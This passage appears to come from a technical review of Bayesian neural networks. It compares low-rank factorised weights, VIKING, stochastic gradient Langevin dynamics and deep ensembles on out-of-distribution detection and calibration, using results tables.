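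VIKING stores only the trained weights and two variances, about half as many numbers as a mean-field network. But it needs more computation, because each projection takes ten backward passes, while an ordinary update takes one. Fadel and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs of VIKING take about as long as 300 epochs of a simple sampling method. They still trained a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. VIKING was more accurate than IVON (88.7 against 87.6 percent) but slightly worse calibrated, and they don't report OOD results for this network.

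### Low-rank weight matrices

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, both make the weights dependent and save memory. They write each $m \times n$ weight matrix as $W = AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ each have a small number $r$ of columns. The entries of $A$ and $B$ have independent Gaussian posteriors, which they fit with Bayes by Backprop. They call the networks singular because matrices of rank $r$ or less have zero volume in the space of all $m \times n$ matrices, so the posterior over $W$ has no ordinary density.

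Two entries of $W$ in the same row share factors from $A$, which gives them the covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{ij'}) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \mathbb{V}[A_{ik}]\; \mathbb{E}[B_{jk}]\; \mathbb{E}[B_{j'k}]$$

Entries in the same column are similarly correlated through $B$. Entries that differ in both row and column are uncorrelated, as in the two-matrix case of Farquhar and colleagues' depth argument. The factorisation amounts to adding a narrow linear layer of $r$ units. The network is still mean-field in its factors, so the dependence between its weights comes from the architecture.

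Toure and Stephens tested OOD detection on clinical records, air-quality measurements and text:

| Training data and unfamiliar data | AUROC, low-rank | AUROC, mean-field | AUROC, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult intensive care, newborns | 0.802 ± 0.018 | 0.770 ± 0.051 | 0.738 ± 0.061 |
| Air quality in Beijing, in Guangzhou | 0.710 ± 0.021 | 0.492 ± 0.039 | 0.730 ± 0.029 |
| Film reviews, news articles | 0.640 ± 0.028 | 0.622 ± 0.019 | 0.657 ± 0.009 |

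The Beijing result is the only clear improvement over mean-field. There, the mean-field network did no better than guessing, although its forecasts for Beijing were about as accurate as the low-rank network's. On the other two tasks, the differences are smaller than the mean-field network's variation between runs. On the film reviews, the low-rank network was also more accurate (80.6 against 75.2 percent).

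A one-dimensional regression shows why a wider posterior isn't enough. Toure and Stephens measured the spread of the sampled functions (the interquartile range) inside and outside the training region:

| Network | Inside | Outside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 0.025 | 0.048 | 1.90 |
| Low-rank | 0.047 | 0.094 | 2.01 |

The low-rank network was nearly twice as uncertain outside the training region, but it was also nearly twice as uncertain inside it. The prediction at the start of this section requires uncertainty to increase only outside. Toure and Stephens describe the extra uncertainty as conservative and desirable. That may be right for some uses, but the result doesn't show that the network distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones much better.

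Their image experiments use only familiar images, so it is still unknown whether low-rank factors raise entropy on letters. On MNIST, the low-rank network had lower mutual information than the mean-field network (0.096 against 0.124 nats) and lower accuracy (97.3 against 98.2 percent). On Fashion-MNIST, its mutual information was slightly higher.

The low-rank network roughly halved peak memory. On the film reviews, it had 1.5 million parameters, compared with 19.8 million for mean-field and 49.6 million for a five-member ensemble. Training time fell from 23.1 to 8.2 minutes, but in a controlled benchmark an epoch took 5.9 seconds instead of 6.5, so most of the reduction must have another cause.

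### Sampling with too little computation

Sampling from the exact posterior avoids the need to choose a posterior family. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics attempts this with little computation by adding noise to ordinary gradient steps, so the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at one point. It places no restriction on dependence between weights, but the samples represent the posterior only if the run is long enough.

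Fadel and colleagues ran it for 300 epochs, a budget similar to VIKING's, and kept a sample every 50 epochs after the first 50:

| Training images | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 0.975 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 0.899 |
| SVHN | 69.8% | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 0.345 |

On Fashion-MNIST, it was the best calibrated of the methods Fadel and colleagues tested. On the colour photographs, it had hardly learned the task. Its confidence was low and its entropy high even on familiar images, so high entropy on unfamiliar ones would not show that it could distinguish the two. They suspect that the method needed many more steps or better tuning.

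A short run can also have the opposite effect and leave predictions overconfident. If the weights stay close to one solution, the sampled networks make nearly the same predictions, and averaging them barely reduces confidence. Accuracy on familiar data would still look fine, so only a comparison between separate runs would reveal the problem.

### Several solutions instead of one

All the Gaussians discussed so far are centered on a single solution. If that solution classifies a photograph of a shoe as a 7, most nearby networks will too, because they use almost the same features. Suppose a two-class network gives the shoe a logit of 4 for the first class. In the tangent model, a Gaussian centered on that network leaves the mean logit at 4. By MacKay's approximation, reducing the confidence to 0.6 would then require a logit variance of about 245. Variance that large could easily worsen predictions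 on familiar images too.

A network trained from a different random start may give the same shoe a logit of −4. Averaging the two networks' predicted probabilities gives one half, though both networks can be confident and correct on familiar images. This is how deep ensembles produced the higher entropies in the original notMNIST histograms. Averaging has this effect only if the networks compute different functions. Reordering a network's hidden units gives another point in weight space with identical predictions, so networks from different peaks of the posterior don't necessarily disagree.

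Toure and Stephens combined both sources of disagreement by training five low-rank networks on the film reviews and drawing 20 samples from each. The AUROC on news articles rose from 0.647 for a single low-rank network to 0.731, compared with 0.658 for the ordinary deep ensemble. Accuracy rose from 79.5 to 81.4 percent, and expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.054. The result comes from a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it suggests that a richer Gaussian-based posterior around one solution doesn't replace having several solutions.

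Disagreement among members may only partly explain why ensembles detect OOD images well. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argue that a larger single network can match an ensemble's OOD performance. A single network's mutual information is zero, so if it detects OOD images equally well, better features must account for much of the benefit. A fair comparison between an ensemble and a mean-field network would therefore match their accuracy as well as their architecture.

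### What else changed in each comparison

The next table shows how closely each comparison isolates dependence between weights. In each row, the method with dependence comes first.

| Comparison | Model and prior | Training | Fit to familiar data | Effect on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow and mean-field, MNIST | Same | Looser bound | 99.3% and 99.1% accuracy | Fewer low entropies on letters |
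| Flow and mean-field, five CIFAR-10 classes | Same | Looser bound | 84% and 78% accuracy | Similar entropies |
| Full and mean-field Gaussian, Naval | Same | Same objective | Log-likelihood 3.37 and 5.79 | Much less overconfident in the gap |
| Linearised Laplace and mean-field, Naval | Laplace prior width tuned | Different objective | Log-likelihood 6.40 and 5.79 | Much less overconfident in the gap |
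| VIKING and IVON, Fashion-MNIST | VIKING prior width learned | Different KL weight and warm-up | 90.0% and 89.7% accuracy | Better ranking |
| Low-rank and mean-field, Beijing | Rank limit changes both | Same method | Similar forecast errors | Better ranking |

The low-rank comparison can't show that mean-field inference misrepresents the original posterior. Restricting the rank changes which functions the network can compute and the prior over them, so the exact posterior changes too. Using a prior chosen over functions also changes the exact posterior, so comparisons that use one have the same limitation.

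Only the Naval comparison between two variational Gaussians and the flow comparisons keep the prior fixed. The Naval comparison is strong evidence that dependence between weights reduces overconfidence in a small regression network, even after allowing for the poorer fit. The flow results are the closest equivalent for images, and they show a gain on letters but no clear change on photographs. VIKING's results on Fashion-MNIST make a further gain plausible, but showing that dependence caused it would require the equal-variance control and entropy histograms.
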